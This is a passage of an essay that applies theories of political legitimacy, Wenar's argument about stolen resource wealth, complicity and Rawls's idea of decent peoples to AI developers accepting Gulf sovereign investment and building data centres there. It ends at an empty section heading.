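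Neither team studied the Gulf. A gap as large as China's would lower the UAE's 82% reported trust to between about 40% and 60%, while one like Russia's would leave it above 70%. High reported trust is therefore compatible with either broad support or a roughly evenly divided country.

### How democracy indices turn these ideas into scores

Three organisations publish the best-known ratings of democracy, and all of them rely heavily on expert judgement. Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores each country from zero to four on 25 questions, ten about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties. The UAE scores zero on whether voters chose its leader, whether parties can organise and whether its courts are independent. Its highest scores are two out of four, for safeguards against corruption and for religious freedom.

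V-Dem, a research project based in Gothenburg, typically has five or more experts rate each of its indicators, as the V-Dem Institute's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset* explains. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines an electoral score, E, with a liberal score, L, for civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive:

Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

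Half of the index comes from multiplying the electoral and liberal scores, so good courts cannot fully make up for bad elections. Singapore's electoral score is 0.43 and its liberal score is 0.77, which gives it an index score of 0.36. The table compares the 2025 scores in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) with the 2026 ratings in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* and Edelman's average trust score.

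| Country | V-Dem index (0–1) | Electoral score | Liberal score | Freedom House (0–100) | Edelman trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 81 | 47 |
| Singapore | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 48 | 64 |
| Qatar | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 25 | not surveyed |
| UAE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 18 | 80 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 9 | 73 |

Among these countries, trust is highest where democracy scores are lowest, so a company that relied on polls would choose different partners from one that relied on the indices. The table also shows that Singapore and the United States differ mainly in their elections, since their liberal scores are too close for V-Dem's experts to tell apart.

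The American liberal score used to be much higher. The country's overall V-Dem index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year fall in its history. V-Dem's experts saw weaker checks on the president and less media freedom, while the scores for elections barely moved, partly because V-Dem updates those only in election years. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators wrote in a commentary that parts of the report were overstated, but they too described the American decline as the big story of the year.

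The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, scores countries out of ten and ranks them. EIU (2026) moved the United States from 28th to 34th. In EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025), Singapore scored 6.18, just above the cut-off of six for a "flawed democracy". Freedom House rates Singapore only "Partly Free". A company that wanted to deal only with democracies could therefore accept Singapore's money or refuse it, depending on which index it used. V-Dem's investigators warn that the cut-offs between such categories are arbitrary.

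The scores also omit much of what the philosophers care about. None includes a threshold above which a government has the right to rule. V-Dem and Freedom House do not measure whether citizens believe in their government, and a monarchy gets almost no credit for providing good hospitals. Adding up points also treats very different things as equivalent. On Freedom House's scale, the UAE's two points for anti-corruption safeguards count as much as half the points available for electing its leader, which Pettit would not accept.

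### The tests applied to three kinds of state

The verdicts below are matters of judgement, and those on Singapore are the least certain. The country has capable courts and public services, but it scores low on elections because it is hard for the opposition to win power.

| Test | What a government must show | Rich monarchy that jails critics | Singapore | United States | What would change the verdict on the monarchy |
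|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | All reasonable citizens could accept the constitution's essentials | Fails | Doubtful | Passes, if officials obey the constitution | Equal political rights and free speech |
| Pettit | Citizens share equal control of the state | Fails | Probably fails | Passes, less clearly since 2025 | An elected body that can overrule the ruler |
| Estlund | Refusing its authority would be wrong | Fails | Doubtful | Passes | An emergency that only the ruler could handle |
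| Raz | People do better by following its rules than their own judgement | Passes on many practical matters, fails on criticism | Passes on most matters | Passes on many matters | Evidence that its rules serve people badly |
| Buchanan | It protects basic rights by decent means, and is democratic if it can be | Fails | Doubtful | Probably passes | Freeing the prisoners and holding real elections |
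| Williams | It keeps order and can justify its rule to those it coerces | Fails towards dissidents | Probably passes | Passes | Support that survives open debate |
| Weber | People believe it has the right to rule | Passes if the belief is sincere | Probably passes | Probably passes | Evidence that people hide their real views |
| Beetham | Its rule fits people's own standards | Unknown | Probably passes | Disputed | Reliable evidence of what citizens expect of a ruler |

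People can despise the politicians in office and still believe that whoever wins an election has the right to govern, so Americans' low trust does not show whether their government passes Weber's test. The Pew Research Center found that about seven in ten Americans are dissatisfied with how their democracy works. Some of them presumably think it fails Beetham's test, which is whether a system meets its own standards. Freedom House began a quarterly assessment of American democracy in November 2026, so the verdicts in that column may soon need revising.

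### Where the theories agree, and where the choice matters

All of these theorists except Weber, who was not offering a moral test, think a ruler needs more than control and obedience to be legitimate. Most give some weight to security and services, but only Raz comes close to treating good results as enough.

These theories agree most strongly in opposing the jailing of critics, though for different reasons. Rawls and Buchanan would object that it violates basic rights, and Pettit that it removes a check on power. On Raz's account it makes bad decisions more likely, while for Williams and Beetham it weakens the evidence that people accept their government. Even Kant, who thought people must obey an illegitimate ruler and may never rebel, insisted that citizens be free to criticise their ruler in print. An unelected government could therefore improve its standing on nearly every theory by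 freeing its critics, even if it held no elections. It would still fail Pettit's test, and Buchanan's too if it was able to hold elections.

Abu Dhabi's government fails the tests of Rawls, Pettit, Estlund and Buchanan, so the choice between them makes no difference to a company considering the emirate's money. A defender of the deal would do best to rely on Raz and specify which authority is at issue. Raz might well support the emirate's authority over a data centre's wiring and cooling, but that would not mean he supported its authority to demand the data inside.

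The choice of theory matters more for Singapore, whose state investors also back Anthropic. A company that followed Raz or Williams could take Singapore's money with few doubts about its government, while one that followed Pettit would object to Singapore nearly as much as to Abu Dhabi. Anyone who accepts Singapore's money but refuses Abu Dhabi's needs a theory in which legitimacy comes in degrees, or a reason for refusing that is unrelated to legitimacy.

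## The view that an unelected ruler's wealth is not the ruler's to invest

A consent theorist who wants a company to refuse an unelected government's money needs a reason for refusing and a threshold for when to refuse. The philosophers Thomas Pogge and Leif Wenar supply both in their work on the oil trade, which starts from ownership. If Abu Dhabi's oil belongs to the people of Abu Dhabi, the ruling family needs their permission to sell it, and presumably to invest the proceeds. A developer that sold shares to the emirate's fund without that permission would be taking money the fund had no right to spend. Neither philosopher was writing about shares, and the argument changes in some ways when applied to investments.

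### Pogge on what the world grants to whoever holds power

In *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources* (2006), Pogge discusses four privileges that other countries grant to anyone who controls a government: borrowing in the country's name, signing treaties for it, buying arms for it and selling its natural resources. Pogge contrasts the last privilege with how the law treats robbery. Someone who buys goods from a gang that overpowered the guards at a warehouse possesses the goods but does not own them. But if a gang overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil, the buyer becomes its owner, and courts and police everywhere will protect the purchase.

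The borrowing privilege works similarly. A ruler who borrows money binds the whole country to repay it, even if he spends it on weapons to use against its people and they later overthrow him.

Pogge worries mainly about the incentives this creates. Anyone who takes power can sell the country's oil and borrow in its name, so more people attempt coups. They can then pay soldiers and buy off rivals without asking anyone for taxes. The privileges also help the Gulf's ruling families stay in power, although these families did not overthrow elected governments and most of them ruled before anyone found oil. A ruler who can sell oil abroad does not depend on taxpayers, who might want something in return.

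Pogge also makes the wider claim that the global order as a whole harms the poor. Risse replies in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?* that this order can plausibly be credited with much of the improvement in human welfare over the past two hundred years. Even if Risse is right, the order could still contain one very bad rule.

### Wenar's argument

In *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, Wenar (2008) argues that companies that buy oil from the worst governments are receiving stolen goods, in the ordinary legal sense. He starts from the claim that a country's natural resources belong to its people. Both main human rights covenants open by declaring that peoples may "freely dispose of their natural wealth and resources", and 151 of the 192 members of the United Nations had ratified at least one of them. Wenar also appeals to intuition. If Ronald Reagan had secretly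 sold the oil off Louisiana to Shell, kept the money and set the FBI on anyone who complained, Americans would have thought he was selling something that belonged to them.

The people can let a state company manage the oil, as in Kuwait, or allow private ownership, as in the United States. Wenar compares them to shareholders. It is normal for most shareholders to pay no attention to what their company's managers do, but something would be seriously wrong if shareholders could not find out what the managers were doing or influence them.

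The next step is that nobody may sell property without the owner's authorisation. A ruler will usually claim that the people gave theirs by not objecting. Wenar accepts that silence can authorise a sale, but only under three conditions, which are close to the ones Simmons set for tacit consent. The owner must:

- "be able to find out about the sales";
- "be able to stop the sales without incurring severe costs"; and
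- "not be subject to extreme manipulation by the seller".

Wenar interprets these conditions generously, so that only governments that clearly violate them fail. Citizens need reliable general information about what the government sells, for how much, and who gets the money. They need some official way to object, even if it is only an unelected advisory council or a chance to present petitions. They must also be able to protest peacefully without fear of exile, prison, torture or death. This interpretation is weaker than the second condition, since an advisory council can object to a sale but cannot stop it.

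The last step in the argument is that the buyer does not gain ownership of the oil. Under American commercial law, a thief cannot pass on ownership. Someone who obtained goods by threats or deception can, but only to a buyer in good faith, meaning one who has had no warning that would lead a prudent person to ask questions. Wenar thinks Freedom House's ratings have given oil companies that warning. Freedom House rated each country from 1 to 7 on political rights and on civil liberties, and the US government used those ratings to decide who received aid. Wenar treats a 7, the worst rating, on either scale as conclusive evidence that the people cannot have authorised any sale. He calculates that more than 600 million barrels of stolen oil were reaching the United States each year, about one-eighth of its oil imports.

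Wenar later developed the argument in his book *Blood Oil*, which sets four conditions. According to Gochberg's (2017) review, citizens must be able to get reliable information about how the state manages their resources, discuss that management freely, and dissent from it without extreme consequences, and nobody may force them to authorise it. The main addition is free discussion, which is harder for a monarchy to provide than a way to submit petitions.

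### Whether the Gulf monarchies fall below the line

Saudi Arabia falls well below this line. Freedom House now reports mainly points, but its scale converts five or fewer of the 40 points for political rights into a 7, and *Freedom in the World 2025* (Freedom House, 2025) gave Saudi Arabia one point. The UAE, with five points, is just below the line, and Qatar, with seven, is just above it. In *The oil curse*, Wenar (2017) names the Saudi government as one from which Western countries should stop buying oil.

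A company that applied the rule mechanically could therefore take money from Qatar's fund but not from MGX. Two points out of 40 seem too few to justify that difference, especially since Freedom House gave Qatar only one point out of four each for independent media and freedom of assembly. Wenar set the threshold at 7 because he wanted cases that no American judge could doubt, so a rating of 6 does not show that people have authorised anything.

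The conditions are a better guide than the rating. The UAE has an advisory council, and Emiratis can find out roughly how much oil their country sells. But the 2011 petition for an elected parliament is the kind of objection that Wenar treats as the bare minimum, and some of its signers went to prison. The UAE therefore fails the second condition, whatever its rating.

Singapore has almost no natural resources, so this argument does not apply to the money its state investors put into Anthropic. Anyone who would accept Singapore's money but refuse Abu Dhabi's could give this as one reason.

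### A dollar from Abu Dhabi's oil to an AI developer

Suppose a Japanese refinery buys oil from Abu Dhabi's state oil company. The company passes a dollar of the price to the emirate's government, which puts it into its sovereign wealth fund, Mubadala. Mubadala puts the dollar into MGX, and MGX uses it to buy new shares in Anthropic. Anthropic spends it on chips.

Wenar's charge fits the refinery best, because the refinery gets the oil, while Anthropic gets only part of what somebody paid for the oil. The law often lets owners claim whatever a thief got in exchange for their property, but a person who accepts stolen cash in good faith and gives something of value in return can usually keep it. Anthropic gave shares in return, but it knew who was behind MGX, so if the money was tainted when MGX held it, the taint would pass to Anthropic. It would not normally pass on to the chipmaker, which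 has no reason to ask where each customer's money came from.

The dollar also mixes with other money on the way. Mubadala borrows and earns profits on earlier investments, and MGX invests money from outside Abu Dhabi as well. If, for illustration, Abu Dhabi supplied 60 cents of each dollar that MGX invested, and half of that came from oil, then 30 cents would be tainted.

Wenar faces a similar problem with goods. If China bought $3 billion of oil from Sudan's government, some of it would go into products that Americans buy, and nobody could tell which ones. He proposes that the American government tax Chinese imports until it has collected $3 billion, and hold the money in trust until Sudan meets the minimal conditions. On this approach, the full sum is still owed even though the oil can't be traced to particular products. By analogy, a developer that had already taken MGX's money might owe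 the emirate's citizens an equal sum, though it is hard to see who would hold it for them.

A more important difference between shares and oil is that MGX still holds its shares in Anthropic, while exported oil is gone. Wenar objects to sales that put resources permanently beyond the people's control. If the money MGX invested belonged to the citizens of Abu Dhabi, so do the shares it bought and any rise in their value. Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic by the close of trading on 19 November 2026, so the citizens may have done very well out of the deal.

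Wenar would not accept this defence, because he thinks nobody may sell another person's property without permission just because the sale is in the owner's interest. He allows a possible exception for owners who are unable to decide for themselves, but a ruler who claimed to act for them could not divert the money to himself or be the reason they were unable to decide. This seems to be the best argument against taking MGX's money. Even if the money itself is not tainted, the developer knows that it is dealing with people who appointed themselves to manage other people's savings.

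The argument is weaker against data centres. A site in Abu Dhabi takes up the emirate's land and probably burns some of its gas, but Wenar limited his argument to resources that rulers sell to foreigners. It is unclear whether powering an American company's computers counts as selling the gas to foreigners.

### Norway's oil fund

Norway, also a hereditary monarchy, invests its oil money much as Abu Dhabi does. The state collects most of the profit from its oil fields and puts it into a fund that buys shares in thousands of foreign companies. A dollar from Norway's oil could reach an AI developer in about as many steps as a dollar from Abu Dhabi's oil, but Wenar would have no reason to call it stolen.

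Norway's king, by contrast, has no say over the fund. The fund answers to an elected parliament, which endorses its overall framework and ethical guidelines. It also publishes its holdings. A party that wanted to divide the money among citizens could campaign on that promise. Most Norwegians probably never look at the accounts, but they could, like Wenar's inattentive shareholders.

The objection to MGX's money is therefore not an objection to oil wealth or state ownership, and it does not depend on how well the money is spent. Abu Dhabi could match Norway's returns and public services and still fail Wenar's test. Under the generous 2008 interpretation of the test, Abu Dhabi could pass without holding an election, but it would have to publish proper accounts and stop punishing people who object.

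### Complicity

Someone who rejects the argument about ownership can still object that a developer helps the rulers do wrong. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, define complicity as contributing to someone else's wrong. On their account, a person who contributes knowingly is complicit even without sharing the wrongdoer's aims.

They hold that the blame depends on how bad the wrong is (B), how responsible the contributor is for contributing (R), how large the contribution is (C), and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose (P). *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, expresses this as a formula:

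Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × P)

Contributors are responsible only if they acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, both that they were contributing and that the other person's act was wrong. If any of these conditions is not met, responsibility (R) is zero and the contributor is not to blame. For example, a bank teller who hands over cash at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not to blame for it.

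Anthropic was competing for capital, which is not coercion, and Amodei had conceded in writing that Gulf money would enrich dictators, so its responsibility (R) is high. The purpose it shares with the wrongdoers (P) is presumably close to zero, because Anthropic does not want Emirati dissidents in prison. Its blame is then roughly R × B × C. Since the badness of the wrong (B) is also high, the blame depends mainly on how much Anthropic contributes to it (C), and a tiny contribution would produce little blame even if the wrong were terrible.

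In a short account of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin grade contributions to a wrong by how close they are to it, how reversible they are and how often they happen. An act that has no effect on a wrong cannot be complicity in it, so Anthropic's later share sales did not make it complicit in the mass trial of 2013. Complicity depends on what a deal helps the rulers to do afterwards.

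A deal may make the rulers richer, but only if the shares go up. A developer that sells them shares at a fair price takes their money and gives them something worth the same, unlike someone who buys their oil, who pays them money. MGX's shares in Anthropic have gone up a lot, but $20 billion is only about a twentieth of what Mubadala owns, and MGX may have to share it with outside investors. Abu Dhabi could pay for its police and prisons without it, so the deal's contribution to the wrong is real but distant and probably small.

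A deal may also lend the rulers prestige. When a company known for its warnings about authoritarian AI names MGX as a significant investor, other businesses may conclude that the emirate is a respectable partner. MGX would get this benefit even if it lost money on the shares. The effect is hard to measure, and is presumably limited because, as Biddle notes, Anthropic seldom acknowledges the stake in public. OpenAI gave the UAE more prestige by announcing it as the first partner in a programme for democratic AI.

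Helping the rulers repress people is a much more direct contribution. An AI tool could help a security agency search messages for signs of dissent. OpenAI's agreement for the UAE's government to use its tools carries this kind of risk, while selling shares to MGX does not, because shares alone do not give it a model to use or any customer's data. The complicity argument is therefore strongest against some sales of AI and weakest against taking investment. Wenar's argument applies to investment but not to what a government does with software.

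Lepora and Goodin describe this blame as *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against an act but other considerations could outweigh it. A developer could admit complicity and still argue that the deal was justified.

### Citizens who share in the wealth

Wenar's main example is Equatorial Guinea, whose president bought a sixth private jet while most of the population lived on less than a dollar a day. Emirati citizens, by contrast, have free healthcare and good schools, and many have well-paid government jobs. The Gulf's small, rich states have avoided much of the poverty and conflict that economists associate with oil. Their citizens may be content for the rulers to sell the oil and invest the proceeds.

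Wenar answers that a company cannot show this where people are afraid to object, because what looks like contentment may be fear. He also thinks the benefits are part of the problem. He describes how governments use oil money to create useless jobs that keep citizens dependent on them, and gives Kuwait as an example. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of a study of oil and politics in the Middle East attributes the weak demand for accountability in the Gulf largely to states there living on oil income instead of taxes.

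Wenar's first answer is too strong, because evidence of what people think is sometimes available even under an authoritarian government. The list experiments in Russia, for example, found that most of Putin's reported support was sincere. The point about dependence also needs care, because voters in democracies often support a party that has raised their pensions, and people still regard that as a real choice. But unlike people who depend on an unelected ruler, those voters can safely change their minds.

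Some critics think Wenar uses the wrong standard. Wisor, in a reply also titled *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, argues that reformers should concentrate on reducing harm instead of enforcing property rights. Wiens (2015), in *Natural resources and government responsiveness*, would judge governments by how responsive they are, and thinks Pogge and Wenar focus too much on accountability. Abu Dhabi might do better by either standard, since its citizens are well off and its rulers may often give them what they want. The prisoners would still have a serious complaint by these standards, while on Wenar's view every citizen has one.

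### Whether a people can own its oil

Wenar's first premise is less secure in the Gulf than elsewhere. Chapman (2025) points out that Saudi Arabia has not ratified either of the covenants Wenar relies on, and neither has the UAE. The UAE's constitution makes natural resources the public property of the emirate where they are found, so the oil is not the ruler's private property even under local law. But a ruler can agree that the oil is public and still claim the right to manage it. Many governments have signed up to the principle of popular control of resources, but Gochberg doubts that they broadly agree on what it means.

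In Cato Unbound's *Living Up to Our Principles* (2008), Wenar says that his proposal is based entirely on property rights. Weis, in *Resources and the Property Rights Curse*, finds this approach promising but thinks Wenar makes several errors in using property law to settle a question of justice. One difficulty is that a people might have the right to govern its oil without owning it, much as a city can regulate buildings it doesn't own. Wenar has replied that this would change the wording of his argument but not its conclusion. But it would matter to a company, because the law on stolen goods protects owners, and doing business with someone who governs without authority, though it may be wrong, is not the same as receiving stolen goods.

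Cosmopolitans, who think that the world's resources belong to everyone equally, object that the citizens of Abu Dhabi have no better claim to its oil than anyone else. Wenar replies that cosmopolitans should still support him, because taking oil away from dictators would spread control over it more equally. This reply is more convincing for Equatorial Guinea than for Abu Dhabi, where control would pass from one rich family to several hundred thousand fairly rich citizens, and the foreign workers who make up most of the population would still have none.

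### The ordinary trade in oil

If Abu Dhabi has no right to invest its oil money, it had no right to sell the oil either, and almost everyone uses oil. Wenar estimates that in 2016 the average American household sent more than $100 to authoritarian governments and armed groups just by buying petrol. A developer that refused MGX's money would still use planes, ships and plastics that depend on the same trade.

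Wenar accepts this and wants Western countries to pass laws that gradually end imports of oil from authoritarian and failed states, as part of a move away from fossil fuels. Western countries have already banned diamonds that fund civil wars. His historical model is Britain's campaign against the slave trade. Gochberg quotes an estimate from the book that the campaign cost Britain about 2% of its national income every year for sixty years. Gochberg thinks Wenar is less clear about the costs to exporting countries, which would probably hurt the poor most. He adds that if bad institutions cause both dependence on oil and bad government, as some recent research suggests, ending the trade might not improve either.

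Refusing an investment is easier than giving up oil. Investors reportedly ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered when it went public, so the company could have sold them all without selling any to MGX, and no poor family in Abu Dhabi would have suffered. But the rulers would not have lost much either. MGX owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, and now that Anthropic is listed, MGX can buy Anthropic shares from other investors without asking the company.

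Wenar saw the same problem with oil. If American companies stopped buying from Sudan, Chinese ones would buy instead, so he proposed tariffs and lawsuits rather than relying on companies to act alone. No similar law stops Gulf funds from investing in American AI, and the US government has encouraged them to invest. A developer might reasonably ask why it should turn down money that its elected government wants it to accept.

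## The view that a company may deal with any lawful partner its own government approves

A developer can answer critics of Gulf money without defending the Gulf's rulers. It can argue that a company may deal with any partner that the law allows and its home government approves, and that elected officials should consider whether that partner has a right to rule. Companies that sell airliners to Qatar or run hotels in Dubai mostly work on this assumption, and few people expect them to have a theory of what makes a government legitimate.

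The economist Milton Friedman gave a version of this argument in 1970. He thought a manager who spends shareholders' money on a social cause is in effect taxing them and choosing how to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either. It seems even worse to leave foreign policy to managers. Government officials have embassies and intelligence services, they can weigh the value of a military base against the fate of a political prisoner, and voters can remove the president they work for.

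Private judgement can also do harm when a company controls something that governments need. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. Whatever his reasons, one businessman had made a decision about a war. AI developers may gain similar power. OpenAI wrote in its principles for national security partnerships that it "is not elected", and that decisions about force and privacy belong to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law.

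This argument is strongest against a company that tries to run its own foreign policy. Turning down an investor falls far short of that, and even Friedman expected managers to respect ethical custom as well as the law. A more defensible version is that a company may refuse partners it dislikes but has no duty to judge them, because its government has already judged them with more information and a better mandate.

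International law gives this version some support. Under the United Nations Charter, all member states are sovereign equals, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that each state may choose its own political system. In the same case, however, the court declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention under customary law. The equality of states makes Abu Dhabi a lawful partner but does not oblige anyone to take its money.

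### Walzer on foreigners' judgement

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), a reply to his critics, the political philosopher Michael Walzer gave outsiders a further reason to hold back. He argued that foreigners should presume that a government fits its people, meaning that it grew out of their history and expresses their political life. Foreigners usually know too little about that history to deny the fit. They may drop the presumption in a few cases, such as when a government massacres or enslaves people. Citizens need not make this presumption, so they may have every right to overthrow a government that foreigners must respect.

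Walzer imagined that Algeria's revolutionaries had set up a repressive religious state, and that Sweden had a chemical that would turn all Algerians into Swedish social democrats if someone put it in their water. He thought the Swedes should not use it, because Algerians value their own religion and politics.

A board in San Francisco probably knows too little about Emirati politics to say what Emiratis want. But Walzer was arguing against foreign intervention, and Anthropic wouldn't change how Emiratis live by declining MGX's money. His presumption gives a company a reason not to try to reform Abu Dhabi, and nobody has asked it to do that.

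The legal philosopher David Luban objected that a government may fit its people only because it has long oppressed them. Walzer's own later work also makes the idea of fit hard to apply to the Gulf. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that citizens are tyrants if they rule over a permanent class of foreign workers who cannot become citizens. Foreigners make up about nine-tenths of the UAE's residents, so it is unclear which people its government is supposed to fit.

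### Rawls on decent peoples

Rawls's principle of legitimacy concerns how citizens of a liberal democracy may treat one another. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that such a society should tolerate societies that are not liberal but are "decent". By tolerating them he meant accepting them as equal members of international society and not using sanctions to make them liberal. His example of a decent society was Kazanistan, an invented Muslim country where only Muslims can hold high office, but people of other faiths can worship freely and the government consults every group.

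Rawls thought liberal peoples would insult decent ones by refusing to treat them as equals, and might also discourage them from reforming. His conditions for counting as a decent people are demanding, though they do not include holding elections. The table applies them to the UAE.

| Rawls's condition | The UAE's record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The country has no aggressive aims and gets what it wants through diplomacy and trade | It joined the war in Yemen in 2015. In 2024 UN experts found credible the reports that it was arming a militia in Sudan, which it denies | Doubtful |
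| Its law secures basic human rights: subsistence, security, personal property, freedom from slavery and forced labour, some freedom of conscience, and similar treatment of similar cases | Most residents are safe and can own property, and religious minorities can worship. Some employers withhold migrants' wages or passports | Partly met |
| Its law places real moral duties on everyone in the territory, and does not rest on force alone | Most residents probably accept the ordinary criminal and commercial law. The law against criticising rulers is harder to defend | Met for most laws |
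| Judges and officials sincerely believe that the law serves a common idea of justice, and will defend it in public | Some may believe this, but the courts are not independent and have tried dissidents in mass trials | Doubtful |
| The government consults every group, allows dissent and gives dissenters a serious reply | An advisory council exists, but some people who petitioned for an elected parliament went to prison | Not met |

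The UAE most clearly fails the last condition. A Rawlsian could excuse it for having no elected parliament, but not for jailing people who asked for one. The country is closer to what Rawls called a benevolent absolutism, which respects most human rights but gives its people no meaningful part in political decisions. He did not count such societies among the well-ordered peoples that liberal peoples must treat as equals. Kuwait, whose elected parliament could question ministers, was probably the Gulf monarchy closest to decency until its emir suspended the parliament in 2024.

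Singapore, by contrast, would almost certainly count as at least "decent" in Rawls's sense. His distinction therefore gives a company a principled reason to accept Singapore's money and refuse Abu Dhabi's, although he was not writing about investors.

Critics such as the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan think Rawls is already too generous to illiberal regimes, because liberals should tolerate people and not the regimes that silence them. Rawls was also less strict about private conduct than this view of companies requires. He thought a liberal government should not pay other peoples to become more liberal, but he allowed private citizens to raise money for that purpose. So he did not expect private bodies to be as neutral as governments, even towards decent peoples.

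### What the United States has approved

The US government permits American companies to deal with the Gulf, and has also put AI at the centre of its own relations with the UAE and Saudi Arabia through agreements made during President Trump's visit in May 2025. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and for the UAE to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi agreement included more than $80 billion of AI investment across the United States and Saudi Arabia.

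The White House said the UAE had promised "stringent measures" to stop chips from reaching China. Two researchers whom The Cipher Brief interviewed that month could not yet tell what those measures would be. One of them, Georgia Adamson, said American cloud companies would operate about 80% of the computing power shipped to the UAE, and that many data centres there barred Chinese nationals. Senate Democrats called the agreements "a breathtaking rollback" of export controls.

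In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to the two countries' own AI companies, G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported in October that HUMAIN planned to add 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer.

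For the UAE, the United States has since dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved recipients. The rule, which the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out, took effect on 10 July 2026. The following can now receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
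- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department acts; and
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Anyone else, including Anthropic, needs a licence or a place on the list. The department also said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX. Restrictions on particular dangerous uses and users still apply to everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the change by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to prevent diversion, and its promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones.

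A company that follows its government's judgement may therefore deal with the UAE, though how much weight that approval deserves is a separate question. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule, and *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the president's family.

### If American companies refuse

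Supporters of these agreements think that if American companies refuse to supply the Gulf, Chinese ones will, because the UAE has the money and energy to build AI data centres and is determined to do so. Egan adds that the country supplying the world's compute will have leverage over the rules for using it. She would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and supply partners with less powerful systems. When The Cipher Brief asked her whether democracy should be a precondition for a deal, she said the governments concerned would never agree to it and that it was better to look at where interests align.

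The UAE did have Chinese options. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* reports that G42 once held shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and that American intelligence found in 2022 that G42 had allegedly supplied Huawei with technology that helped China's military extend the range of its missiles. G42 later agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as it sought American chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. That agreement is probably the best evidence that dependence on American technology gives the United States some control, though an Abu Dhabi fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly took over G42's Chinese holdings.

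But China could not easily have replaced the whole American offer. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The UAE agreement provided for 500,000. Chinese output has presumably grown since, but in 2025 an American refusal would have left the Gulf with far less computing power.

The United States has also given up some of its leverage. When each shipment needed a licence, officials could refuse the next one if a buyer broke its promises. They can still take a company off the approved list, but Adamson warned that chips already delivered would be hard to get back. Soliman (2026) argued in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that fixed security standards would encourage other countries to choose American technology over Chinese. Predictable rules make a supplier more attractive,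 but they give officials fewer chances to ask buyers for anything new.

The July rule does not require the UAE to treat its critics better. It even makes it easier for the UAE government to receive some goods that the United States restricts under its "crime control" export rules, which are partly meant to protect human rights. American officials seem to have used their leverage to keep chips away from China and to attract investment.

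The strategic case also defends American policy better than it defends any one company's choice. If OpenAI had turned Abu Dhabi down, seven other American companies on the approved list could have used the site before Abu Dhabi needed to turn to Huawei. The argument is weaker still for investment. A Chinese company cannot replace Anthropic as the seller of Anthropic's shares, and refusing MGX's money would not have sent any chips to a different country. MGX might have invested the money in a Chinese developer instead, but its large holdings in American developers suggest it would not have.

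### OpenAI's defence of building in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI relied heavily on its own government's approval when it announced its Abu Dhabi project. It said it had developed the agreement in close coordination with the US government, thanked President Trump for making it possible, and described the project as a way to help allies use AI "responsibly and securely". It also said the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population, which would extend the project's benefits to many people whom Abu Dhabi does not govern.

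The company's executives have also made a political argument. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, presented the site as a chance to build AI on "democratic rails", according to Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, has argued that working with undemocratic governments can make them more open. Red Hot Cyber, summarizing his remarks, adds that this works only sometimes.

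OpenAI also promises, in *Our approach to localization*, that its models' "red-line principles" on safety and human rights apply everywhere, including in its country partnerships. These principles could stop ChatGPT from helping an Emirati official find dissidents, but they could not protect an Emirati who published a petition written with ChatGPT. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* quotes a warning that the UAE's existing limits on speech would apply to OpenAI too.

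OpenAI no longer treats American approval as sufficient for police and military uses of its models. In principles published in July 2026, two days before the chip rule took effect, it said that being an ally or partner of the United States "is not enough on its own". OpenAI will also consider democratic governance, human rights and oversight, and it may end a partnership that goes wrong. This is sensible, but it means OpenAI has to judge governments itself. If it can judge the UAE as a buyer of police software, it can probably also judge it as the host of a one-gigawatt data centre.

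### Legal deals that a company should still refuse

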